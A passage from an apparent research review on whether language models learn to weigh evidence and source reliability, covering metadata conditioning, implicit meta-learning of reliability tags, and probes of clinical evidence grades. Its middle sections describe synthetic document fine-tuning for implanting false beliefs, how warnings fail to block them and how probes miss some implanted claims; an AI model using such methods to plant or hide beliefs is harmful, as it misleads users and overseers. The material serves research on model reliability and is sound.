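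Krestnikov withdrew a stronger claim made in the first version of the paper, that models reject errors that are harder to summarise. The claim rested on an experiment in which going from one false rule to two raised pairwise wins from 47% to 79%. Wins rose because the second rule split the same probability among more wrong answers. The correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

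The result seems to depend on whether the model can learn to predict the error. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was about 55% to 57% when the training text used a wrong answer picked at random. It fell to 43% to 45% when one digit of the problem determined the wrong answer. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the training text, so the lower share could reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a move towards the false rule. In an exception to the main result, the largest of the four smaller models had a share of 55.6% for one simple rule that changed only the first multiplication. Some consistent errors are therefore filtered out, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

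When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model favoured the error in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 in 90%. The models were small and trained on mathematics, but the result counts against the idea that prediction alone sorts good evidence from bad. The medical literature contains many mistakes that are consistent rather than random. For example, training a model before the large stroke trial of compression stockings would have rewarded it for predicting that guidelines recommend them.

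### What is true and what sounds true

The fourth premise requires a model to learn the property itself rather than a correlate. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models learn truth or only plausibility. They used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, mainly from the open OLMo3 models. The prompt contains correctly labeled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, followed by surprising claims for the model to label, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true. A model that has learned from the examples to judge claims by whether they sound true will label the Mercury claim "false".

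The models switched back and forth between plausibility and truth from checkpoint to checkpoint instead of moving gradually from one to the other. They did the same on several other tests of this kind. In one test, the answers to the sample sums in the prompt are 1, 2 and 3, and the model must work out the next sum instead of writing 4. The larger OLMo3 model was 81% accurate after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its performance on standard benchmarks were stable over the same period.

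If two checkpoints have nearly the same penalty but only one follows truth, the penalty barely determines whether a model follows truth or plausibility. Something similar could easily happen with evidence, where "sounds well supported" would often predict text as well as "is well supported". Wen and colleagues found that larger models switched less on the easier tests but still switched on harder ones.

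### Telling the model where a text comes from

If models benefit from inferring the origin of a text, stating the origin should help them learn. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of each document's website before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained without the names averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

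When Gao and colleagues replaced every website's name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. The model only needed a label showing which documents belonged together, so the score doesn't establish that it had learned which websites to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have worked out which groups were useful, or grouping may help a model organise what it learns without any knowledge of quality.

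Naming a website in the prompt did affect the trained model's scores. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no website named, 60.9% with the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% with 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model could have stored the sites' reputations for accuracy. The difference could also arise because trivia sites contain many short questions followed by short answers, the format the test requires.

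Later experiments tested labels closer to quality. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. With the full web address (URL) in front of each text, training on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels brought no clear benefit. Even the web addresses helped only when the test prompt contained five worked examples, raising the average score from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, the average was 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without them. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different training data and test software.

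The quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. All the pages had already passed a quality filter, so the scores took only three values. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with scores in steps of a tenth of a point, and training with these on 60 billion tokens also matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Giving the model both the finer score and the web address brought no further gain.

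A model may even pick up quality without a label. In another run, Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every text. The model learned to attend to them differently for low-, medium- and high-quality documents, but its attention did not separate topics or formats as clearly. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, that a model can infer such a property from the text. However, the quality scores measure how educational a page is, as judged by another language model. A clear lesson about a single small trial could score higher than a badly written report of a large one. The scores may also follow style closely, and the experiment has no lexical baseline to rule this out.

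Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the origin of a text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated training sequences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Some models never received labels. Others received labels for one, three or all five of the choices in half of their training sequences. The test was to complete a sequence grammatically, without any labels:

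| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Probes gave similar results. After five tokens, they could recover the grammar from the hidden states of the model trained without labels, but were close to chance for the models trained with three or five. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into inferring the source from the text and predicting the next token given the source. Labels make the second part easier to learn but give the model less practice at the first. When the prompt is long, the source is easy to infer, so the better predictions outweigh the weaker inference. This fits the finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples.

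Developers have begun to use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. *MAPLE* (2026), which studied news, suggests that web addresses are useful partly because they identify the outlet. Such training could well strengthen the source reputations a model has stored. If the grammar results carry over, it could also weaken the model's ability to judge a short, unlabelled claim, such as one in a user's one-line medical question.

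### From truth and origin to support

Next-token training can lead a model to represent truth, at least for facts it has memorised, and to infer what kind of source a text comes from. It is harder to argue that training leads a model to represent how well evidence supports a claim, because doing so helps it predict the next token only when texts that look alike so far continue differently because of the evidence behind them.

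Suppose that many news reports describe treatments in the same words, but half of the treatments have large trials behind them and half have one small trial. Each report then gives the result of a later trial, which confirms the finding in 90% of cases after large trials and 50% after a small one. A model that has only the wording should predict confirmation with a probability of 70% every time, for an average penalty of 0.61. A model that has also stored information about the trials can reduce the penalty to 0.51, so the reward for representing support is 0.10. If reports based on large trials instead used "improves" and the others used "may improve", a model could reach 0.51 from the wording alone, and training would not reward it for also representing support.

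Training on some texts rewards a model for representing the quality of evidence. If a systematic review gives the number of trials and participants before its rating of the evidence, the model has to use those details to predict "high" or "very low". But it could often predict the rating with a simple rule, such as expecting a higher grade when there are more participants. There is also a conjecture that published statistics contain too few inconsistencies for a model to learn to check them.

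Nobody has measured how much training on real text rewards a model for representing how well studies support a claim. Ravfogel and colleagues used statements that are right or wrong with no studies behind them, and Krestnikov used solutions that either follow the rules of mathematics or break them. Fine-tuning on source tags and warnings comes closer, but it varies the reliability of a document rather than the strength of the evidence for a claim. Isolating the effect of support would require training texts that match in truth, origin and wording and differ only in the studies behind their claims.

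## Whether models learn to discount documents marked unreliable

Training text includes many documents that a careful reader would discount, either because the source is careless or because the document carries a warning, such as a retraction notice above a medical paper. A model has to learn the wording of these documents to predict them, but it doesn't have to use their claims anywhere else. To find out whether it does, researchers fine-tune a model on documents that contain invented or false claims and are marked unreliable, then ask it about the claims without showing the documents.

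Whether models learn to discount documents marked unreliable depends heavily on the marker. Models have learned to discount text carrying a meaningless tag that accompanied misleading statements earlier in training, but they mostly fail to discount documents labeled false in plain English.

### A tag that predicts which statements are useful

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Each "definition" consists of a tag, an alias and a name. The tag is a string of six random characters that has no meaning for the model before the experiment. Separate documents contain questions about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Definitions and questions never appear together, so the model can use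 a definition only if it has stored it.

They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

- In stage one, the definitions of 1,000 people have a reliable tag, and the answers to the questions fit the person named. The definitions of another 1,000 have an unreliable tag, and the answers don't fit. For example, a definition may link "abc" to Socrates while the answers say that abc lived in the UK. The model trains on five questions about each alias, and the researchers keep a sixth for testing.
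- In stage two, the model trains only on definitions of new people, 320 with each tag. There are no questions, so nothing in this stage rewards the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked all six questions about the new aliases and counted how often the answers fitted the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, a difference the paper calls small but significant. It calls the effect "implicit meta-learning", because stage one changed what the model learned from later text and the researchers used only ordinary next-token training. The model predicted the definitions themselves equally well with either tag, so it had memorised both kinds but made more use of those tagged reliable when it answered questions.

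A more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", produced a larger gap between the tags. However, definitions with a third tag, which had not appeared in stage one, led to even better results on this question than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, though the reliable tag did better than the third when they merged the two stages. The two-stage result makes it hard to say whether the model had learned to trust the reliable tag or only to discount the unreliable one.

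They also varied how well the tag predicted whether a stage-one definition was right. The tag made no difference when each version was right half the time, and its effect grew as it became more predictive. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag. Yet it had trained on five answers about each alias that contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones. The model had learned something like a source reputation and gave it more weight than the evidence about the particular claim, whereas a careful reader would normally let five direct observations override a source's reputation.

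The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. It also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial task with numbers, so it doesn't require earlier training on ordinary text.

### News outlets and writing styles

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a closely related experiment in which two sources contradict each other. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, each of which agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, what the other 20 chatbots do:

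| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it in 92% of cases. This is sensible if the model can give only one answer, because always choosing the more reliable source produces the most correct answers. The 60% in the last row may reflect a slight initial preference for TechNews as a source on chatbots. In these tests, the model only had to recall the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, the early results were inconclusive.

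Models also prefer some kinds of text to others before anyone teaches them a tag, so a document's wording affects what they store from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. A newspaper-style biography might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing, and a novel-style one that she was born in Paris. After training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred correctly spelled biographies to misspelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers was just as strong, at 64.8%, when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the test.

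Li and colleagues suggest that these preferences come from agreement with other text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often added neutral biographies supported each group. With equal support, the model had almost no preference. As the difference in support grew, the model increasingly favoured the better-supported group, even for people who had no neutral biographies. The same happened when both versions came from one newspaper and differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. They also reversed the preference for newspaper style over novels by adding biographies that supported the novels nine times out of ten.

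In all three studies, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text, which may be false. A widespread mistake could therefore lead a model to favour the sources that repeat it, as in Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention this risk for conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

### How a tag could change what a model learns

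Stage one teaches the model to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag because relying on them increases its penalty. Suppose the model has to predict where abc lived, and the answer in the training text is "UK". If it relies on the definition that links abc to Socrates, it might give "UK" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. If it ignores the definition and guesses, it might give "UK" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.6. This doesn't explain why the difference in treatment carries over to the new definitions in stage two, which no question ever contradicts.

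One possible explanation is that the tags have come to mean "is" and "isn't". In a later online summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov objects that this would explain how a model reads a tag in the prompt, but not why the tag changes how training updates the model. The researchers also ran stage two alone on a new model, replacing the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about who an alias was, but not when tested with questions about attributes such as the person's country.

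Another possible explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. If so, the model's hidden states as it answers a question might show which tag an alias had. When the definitions put the tag before the alias, a linear probe couldn't detect which tag a stage-one alias had, or even whether the alias had a definition. The probe could detect both when the alias came first, but implicit meta-learning occurred with either order. Selective retrieval is therefore a wrong or incomplete explanation. The result also suggests that a model can discount a source without keeping a readable record of which claims came from it. A probe for source reliability could fail on such a model even though reliability had affected its training.

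The best-supported explanation involves gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. After stage one, the gradients of new definitions were more similar in direction to those of the matching questions and answers when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Learning a reliable definition should therefore also move the model further towards the right answers than learning an unreliable one. The researchers measured this before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, so the difference must have come from stage one. They don't know what causes it. Theory suggests that training on small batches encourages gradients to align. The effect did shrink as batches grew, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell too.

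*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect more abstractly, as the model inferring a hypothesis about the source. If a source's statements keep fitting the rest of the training text, the model would infer that the source is reliable, because that would explain the fit. This account is consistent with the results but doesn't identify what happens in the weights.

### Warnings in plain English

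The evidence suggests that a random tag works better than a warning such as "this document is false" at getting a model to discount a document, even though the model has to learn what the tag signals and can already interpret the warning.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied synthetic document fine-tuning, a method for giving models false beliefs. They had one language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned a second model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They measured belief by how often the second model's answers agreed with the false claim rather than the true one. They tested 24 claims, from plausible news events to "egregious" ones such as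 that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained models used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The models also usually kept to the claims when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles.

To test warnings, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false statements. Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

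*Negation Neglect* (2026) found much the same in a larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-397B. The training documents asserted a fabricated claim and repeatedly called it false. Training raised the model's belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

Slocum and colleagues did find an instruction that kept the model from believing false claims. They trained the model on conversations with an assistant whose opening instructions stated the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instructions, the model didn't believe the claims. Both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend seem to matter. A simple warning in conversations reduced belief only in egregious claims, and an instruction to pretend in ordinary documents reduced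 belief but didn't always prevent it.

They conjecture that, with the instruction, training changes how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the model could predict the assistant's replies by copying claims from the opening instructions, which left less for it to store. But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the claims and had little effect.

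### Recognising a false document and learning from it

The models could recognise the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether the marked documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. On most topics, the original Llama model rated even training documents without a warning as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with one. It still absorbed the claims in the unmarked documents during training, and afterwards it rated the documents as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than real web pages.

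In the terms used for evidence in a prompt, the model can identify unrealistic documents, but this ability does not influence what it learns from them. Slocum and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may not assess whether a document is realistic while training on it, or its assessment may have little effect on what it learns.

Models can respond much more strongly to a statement about reliability when it is in the prompt. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was labeled 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was labeled 90% reliable. But Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability about equally often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried putting each definition directly before the question. The model learned to use new definitions with the reliable tag and ignore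 those with the unreliable tag. It could use the tag and the definition together because both were in the prompt when it answered.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known experts and institutions, believable invented ones or none at all, and belief was about the same each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, though it also made many documents more generic. These results suggest that what a model has learned about sources' reputations has little effect on what it absorbs when all the documents agree. The style preferences that Li and colleagues found could still matter when documents conflict, because the model then has to favour one version.

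The plausibility of the claim mattered more. Slocum and colleagues used the probability that the original model gave to the false answers to predict how well training would implant each claim. This prediction accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Models do resist some false documents, but mainly because the claims conflict with what they have already learned. A model would have little stored knowledge to set against a claim about an obscure new drug, and a warning would be most useful in such cases.

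### What probes found about implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one true and one matching the implanted claim. In most cases the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The egregious claims were again the main exception. Persuasive instructions in the prompt, without fine-tuning, affected the probe's classifications similarly, but models given only these instructions often abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe's classification of a claim as true therefore doesn't show how firmly a model will hold to it.

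They then looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also used 20 topics on which it had received no extra training. They trained a new probe to separate true from false statements on all but one of these topics, then tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

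Where the probe succeeded, it may have picked up the style of the training documents. The researchers found that it relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The implanted true claims should have prevented the probe from simply detecting synthetic text, but they may not have removed every difference in vocabulary. These documents had no warnings, so the probes can't show whether a warning affects the hidden states.

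### How the results could fit together

The experiments differ in what else the model had to predict. In stage one of the tag experiment, relying on a definition with the unreliable tag made the model worse at predicting answers in other documents. In the experiments with warnings, accepting the false claim did not make other training documents harder to predict, except for any web pages that mentioned the subject.

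Suppose a document with a warning says that cakes bake at 450°F. If training raises the probability of "450" from 0.01 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The model could get the same reduction by learning that cakes bake at 450°F or by learning that documents with this warning say so. The high rates of belief suggest that models mostly learn the first lesson, which is simpler, although nobody has shown that this is why the rates are high.

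If the explanation is right, a warning should work better after the model has learned that statements with such warnings don't help it predict other text. Researchers could test this by repeating stage one with "The following statement is false" instead of the unreliable tag, then training the model on the cake documents. The experiment with "is" and "is not" was similar, but it left out stage one.

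The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, since both are consistent with markers that reduce what a model absorbs without preventing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small difference between two tags, and in stage one the model still absorbed some definitions that carried the unreliable tag. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents about a single claim, and that much repetition could easily hide a modest discount on each document.

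### Whether fine-tuning is a good guide to pretraining

Pretraining, the original training on large amounts of varied text, differs from these experiments in ways that could make discounting weaker or stronger. Correct statements elsewhere in pretraining text often contradict a false claim, whereas the synthetic documents about cakes were all consistent. Narrow fine-tuning also makes a subject unusually prominent. Before Slocum and colleagues added ordinary web pages and took other precautions, their models brought up the implanted subject when answering only distantly related questions. Warnings may therefore fail less badly when a false document is one among many.

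The evidence for learned discounting comes from tags with a fixed form and position, which are much easier to learn than most real signs of unreliability. A website's address is a similar label, but adding addresses in pretraining brought mixed results. Berglund and colleagues point out that a larger and more varied training set could make the relevant facts harder for a model to find, but could also make them easier to find because the model would know more about the world. Implicit meta-learning was stronger in larger models but weaker with larger batches, and the largest language models train with very large batches.

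Both sets of experiments are also limited because the markers indicated whether statements were right or wrong, not how strong the evidence for them was. A model could learn to ignore false documents without learning to give less weight to an accurate report of a single small trial.

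## Clinical evidence grades inside models and in their answers

A June 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh is the most direct test of whether language models represent evidence grades. It covered 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, of which twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four were trained to write out their reasoning. For each medical claim, a probe predicted the evidence grade from the model's hidden state, and a separate prompt asked the model for the grade. The probes did better than guessing on every model, but the models' own answers mostly did not. A classifier given only the words of each claim did better than the probes.

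More than 96% of the grades came from an automated score computed from word counts, so these results give less support than they seem to for the view that models have learned only the wording that goes with strong and weak evidence.

### Where the grades came from

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied the 20,611 graded claims:

| Source | Graded claims | Basis of the grade | Grades present |
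|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank of the trial's automated risk-of-bias score | Moderate, low, very low |
| Medical reversals | 395 | Apparent strength before the reversal, "high" by default | High |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel on public health programmes | 224 | The panel's finding and its stated strength | High, moderate, low |
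| US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel on screening and other preventive care | 122 | The panel's letter grade | All four |

*Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds new trials automatically and can list the larger and better ones first. To rank them, Marshall and colleagues trained a classifier on the abstracts of trials whose risk of bias Cochrane reviewers had assessed. It counts single words and short sequences of words in the title and abstract, then estimates the probability that the trial has a low risk of bias. This score was meant to help rank trials, not to grade evidence. It ranked new abstracts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but was poor at yes-or-no decisions. It found only 46% of the low-risk trials, and only 44% of the trials it classified as low-risk really were. Marshall and colleagues chose not to predict particular kinds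 of bias because abstracts often leave out the necessary details.

Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials by this score and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them in one grade. The grades are relative, so a trial could move from "low" to "moderate" if enough worse trials were added. They also reflect only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating, so a trial with 30 patients could rank above one with 3,000.

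The claims are short extracts about each trial's findings, with a median length of 22 words. A typical one graded "very low" is that polished surfaces were "insignificantly" rougher than glazed ones. Even an expert couldn't tell from this sentence how the researchers assigned the treatments or how many results were missing, so experts might fail the test too. The study has no human comparison.

Each reversal text is supposed to express the old belief, but the example Tayebi Arasteh prints describes the trial that overturned it. It reports that lockable boxes for pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning in a trial of about 53,000 households in rural Sri Lanka, and it ends by calling this a reversal. The text is labelled "high" and "false", although it reports the trial's result accurately. The reversal texts also have a median length of 130 words, so a probe could identify most of them by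 their length or the word "reversal".

### What the probes recovered

The median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8 (range 69.5 to 75.7); guessing would score 50. Probes trained on shuffled grades had a median of 44.8. The scores from probes trained on the real grades had a rank correlation of 0.37 with those grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering.

The probes' accuracy is less impressive. They chose the right one of the four grades in a median of 47.0% of cases, but always answering "low" would score 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Only three of the 22 probes beat that score. Tayebi Arasteh instead compares the probes with random guessing, which would score 25%. The study also proposes using probes to flag claims with weak support for a human to check. These probes were 70.6% accurate at separating "low" and "very low" claims from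 the rest, but flagging every claim would have been 72.9% accurate. A constant answer can't raise the AUROC or the rank correlation, so the probes did learn something, but the accuracy figures exaggerate how much.

The AUROC is also an average of four values, one for separating each grade from all the others. The "high" grade makes up a quarter of the average, although only 77 test claims have it. Those claims look quite different from the trial extracts. If the probes recognised them perfectly, the other three grades would average only about 62. This is close to the median of 59.9 that Tayebi Arasteh found within a single source, where differences between sources can't reveal the grade.

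Larger models did not give better results. In the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 75.7 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 70.4 at 14 billion, then rose slightly to 72.5 at 32 billion. Extra medical training had no reliable effect, and the reasoning models averaged 2.2 points lower than the others. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' hidden states stay closer to the surface of the text, so a linear probe can easily read them.

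Overfitting is another possible explanation. Larger models generally have longer hidden states, so their probes have more weights to fit to the same 14,425 training claims and can more easily learn chance patterns in them. This wouldn't explain the reasoning models' lower scores, because their hidden states are as long as those of the models they were built from.

### The grades that models stated

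When asked to rate the evidence behind each claim as high, moderate, low or very low, the models were right in a median of 22.2% of cases. With eight worked examples, two for each grade, the median was 21.8%. Six models gave no usable answers without examples, so Tayebi Arasteh excluded them from that comparison. The probes' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the models' without examples and 27 points higher with them. The study describes this difference as information that models have but do not express.

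Part of the gap comes from the probes having a much easier task. They were trained on thousands of graded claims, so they could learn that "low" was the most common grade and which kinds of sentences received it. The models had only the names of the grades and at most eight examples, split evenly among the four grades.

A model could also reasonably call most findings from randomised trials "moderate", since GRADE starts such trials at "high" and lowers the rating for problems. Answering "moderate" every time would score 24.6%. Given no examples, the models were 14 points more accurate than the probes on "moderate" claims, but about 40 points less accurate on "low" and "very low" ones.

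Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on which grade a model tends to give. The median correlation between stated and actual grades was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the probes on the same claims. The models' answers contained almost no information about these grades. But if the probes mostly picked up vocabulary that predicts an automated score, this gap doesn't show that the models represent the quality of the evidence and leave it out of their answers. Tayebi Arasteh also accepts that better prompts or a little fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

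### Whether the probes found more than wording

The lexical baseline reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe on any model. A classifier that combined the words with the hidden states scored 5.6 points lower on average than one that used the words alone, and it did not do better for any model. The probes were also 8 to 9 points worse than word counts at deciding which of two claims had the higher grade, whether or not the claims used similar words.

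This comparison favours word counts. The Trialstreamer grades come from the words of an abstract, and the lexical baseline uses an extract of the same abstract, so one word-count classifier is predicting the output of another. If drug trials tended to get better grades than surgery trials, for example, the name of a drug would help to predict the grade, however well the researchers ran that trial. A model that judged each trial correctly would give grades that differ from many of these labels, and could easily score below the baseline.

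The combined classifier could have matched the lexical baseline by giving the hidden states no weight, so its lower score suggests that it overfitted to noise in them. The score dropped by only 2.0 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 7.2 for the one with 14 billion parameters, which is consistent with overfitting, although the drop was 4.7 at 32 billion. Adding the hidden states did not improve the score with this method, but it might with one less prone to overfitting.

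After Tayebi Arasteh removed everything that the lexical score could explain, the probes' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the grades. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not statistically significant in any model, which is hard to interpret because, with 3,093 claims, a correlation of that size would normally be more than six standard errors from zero. If the figure is right, a small part of the signal is not in the word counts.

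There is better evidence that the probes detect more than the most obvious features of wording. They scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier based on a claim's length, how common its words are, and its density of hedges such as "may" and "appears to". After Tayebi Arasteh removed the effect of those features, the probes' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the grades.

Differences between sources also can't fully explain the result, because the AUROC is 59.9 within a single source. Vocabulary could still explain it, because trials from the same source can differ in subject, and some subjects may have better trials than others. The result is consistent with either a weak representation of support or a representation of the medical field.

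### Transfer between grading schemes

Tayebi Arasteh also trained the probes on two of the three schemes, which were Trialstreamer and the two panels, and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 for shuffled grades. Across medical topics within the collection, the median was 58.0, but topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were for topics whose claims came from a single source with its own pattern of grades, so the probes were probably detecting the source.

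A model that represents only wording would fail this way, but so could one that grades evidence well, because the schemes measure different things. The US Preventive Services Task Force, for example, combines the certainty of the evidence with the size of the benefit. It gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh treats both a D and the panel's rating for insufficient evidence as "very low", although the paper also describes the D claims as "settled" and false. A probe that correctly detected good evidence against screening for genital herpes would therefore score lower.

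The panel's claims do have the advantage of covering all four grades in the same short style, as in "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy", which is graded "high". The claims give no information about any studies, so a model would have to rely on what it has stored about the subject. The 122 claims are too few to train a reliable probe but would be enough for a separate test of the grades that models state. Pooled results can't replace that test, because Trialstreamer claims outnumber the panel's by more than 160 to one.

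### Grade, truth and certainty

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether the grade probes were detecting truth instead, using a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. The direction for grade was at right angles to the direction for truth and predicted truth no better than chance (AUROC 50.4). Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models represent grade and truth separately.

But the probes recovered the grade from this set almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9, up from 71.8 in the main test, which suggests a shortcut. Nearly all the "low" claims came from Evidence Inference, a collection of single-trial findings written to one template, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo." These claims have no grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned "low" to every significant finding. The "high" claims were panel findings and the long reversal texts. The grade probe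 could therefore have succeeded by separating one source from the others, and there is no reason to expect that distinction to predict whether a claim is true.

The right angle is also weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The angle was 89.3 degrees in the original, unbalanced collection, even though the grade direction predicted truth there with an AUROC of 84.2. The models may also have represented the truth of these claims only weakly. A probe trained to detect truth among the "low" claims had a median AUROC of 58.5, tested on only 34 claims.

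Finally, Tayebi Arasteh pushed the hidden states of six models along the grade direction and measured the effect on the probabilities of words expressing certainty. The effect was no larger than with random directions. It should have been larger if this direction controlled how strongly the models state claims. But a direction learned from these labels may mostly reflect sources and vocabulary, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from the result.

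### When the model can read the study

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether models can judge a trial from its full report, usually by asking them to assess its risk of bias with a Cochrane tool. With the older tool, RoB 1, the assessor judges each type of bias directly. The newer one, RoB 2, has 22 questions in five areas and fixed rules that turn the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

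Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models the full text of 200 trials and compared their risk-of-bias ratings with published ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.27 and 0.39 for RoB 1 but only between 0.06 and 0.13 for RoB 2. Three of the models were much stricter than the human reviewers. For example, the reviewers agreed with only 38% of ChatGPT o3's high-risk ratings on RoB 2. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, the models' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only between 0.34 and 0.52.

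Human reviewers don't do much better on RoB 2. Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical agreement values of 0.15 to 0.20 for trained people. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers assessed 46 trials and agreed on joint ratings, but these differed significantly from Cochrane's published ratings. Earlier estimates of agreement between people range from 16% to 81%, according to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. Low agreement with a published rating is therefore weak evidence that a model can't judge a trial.

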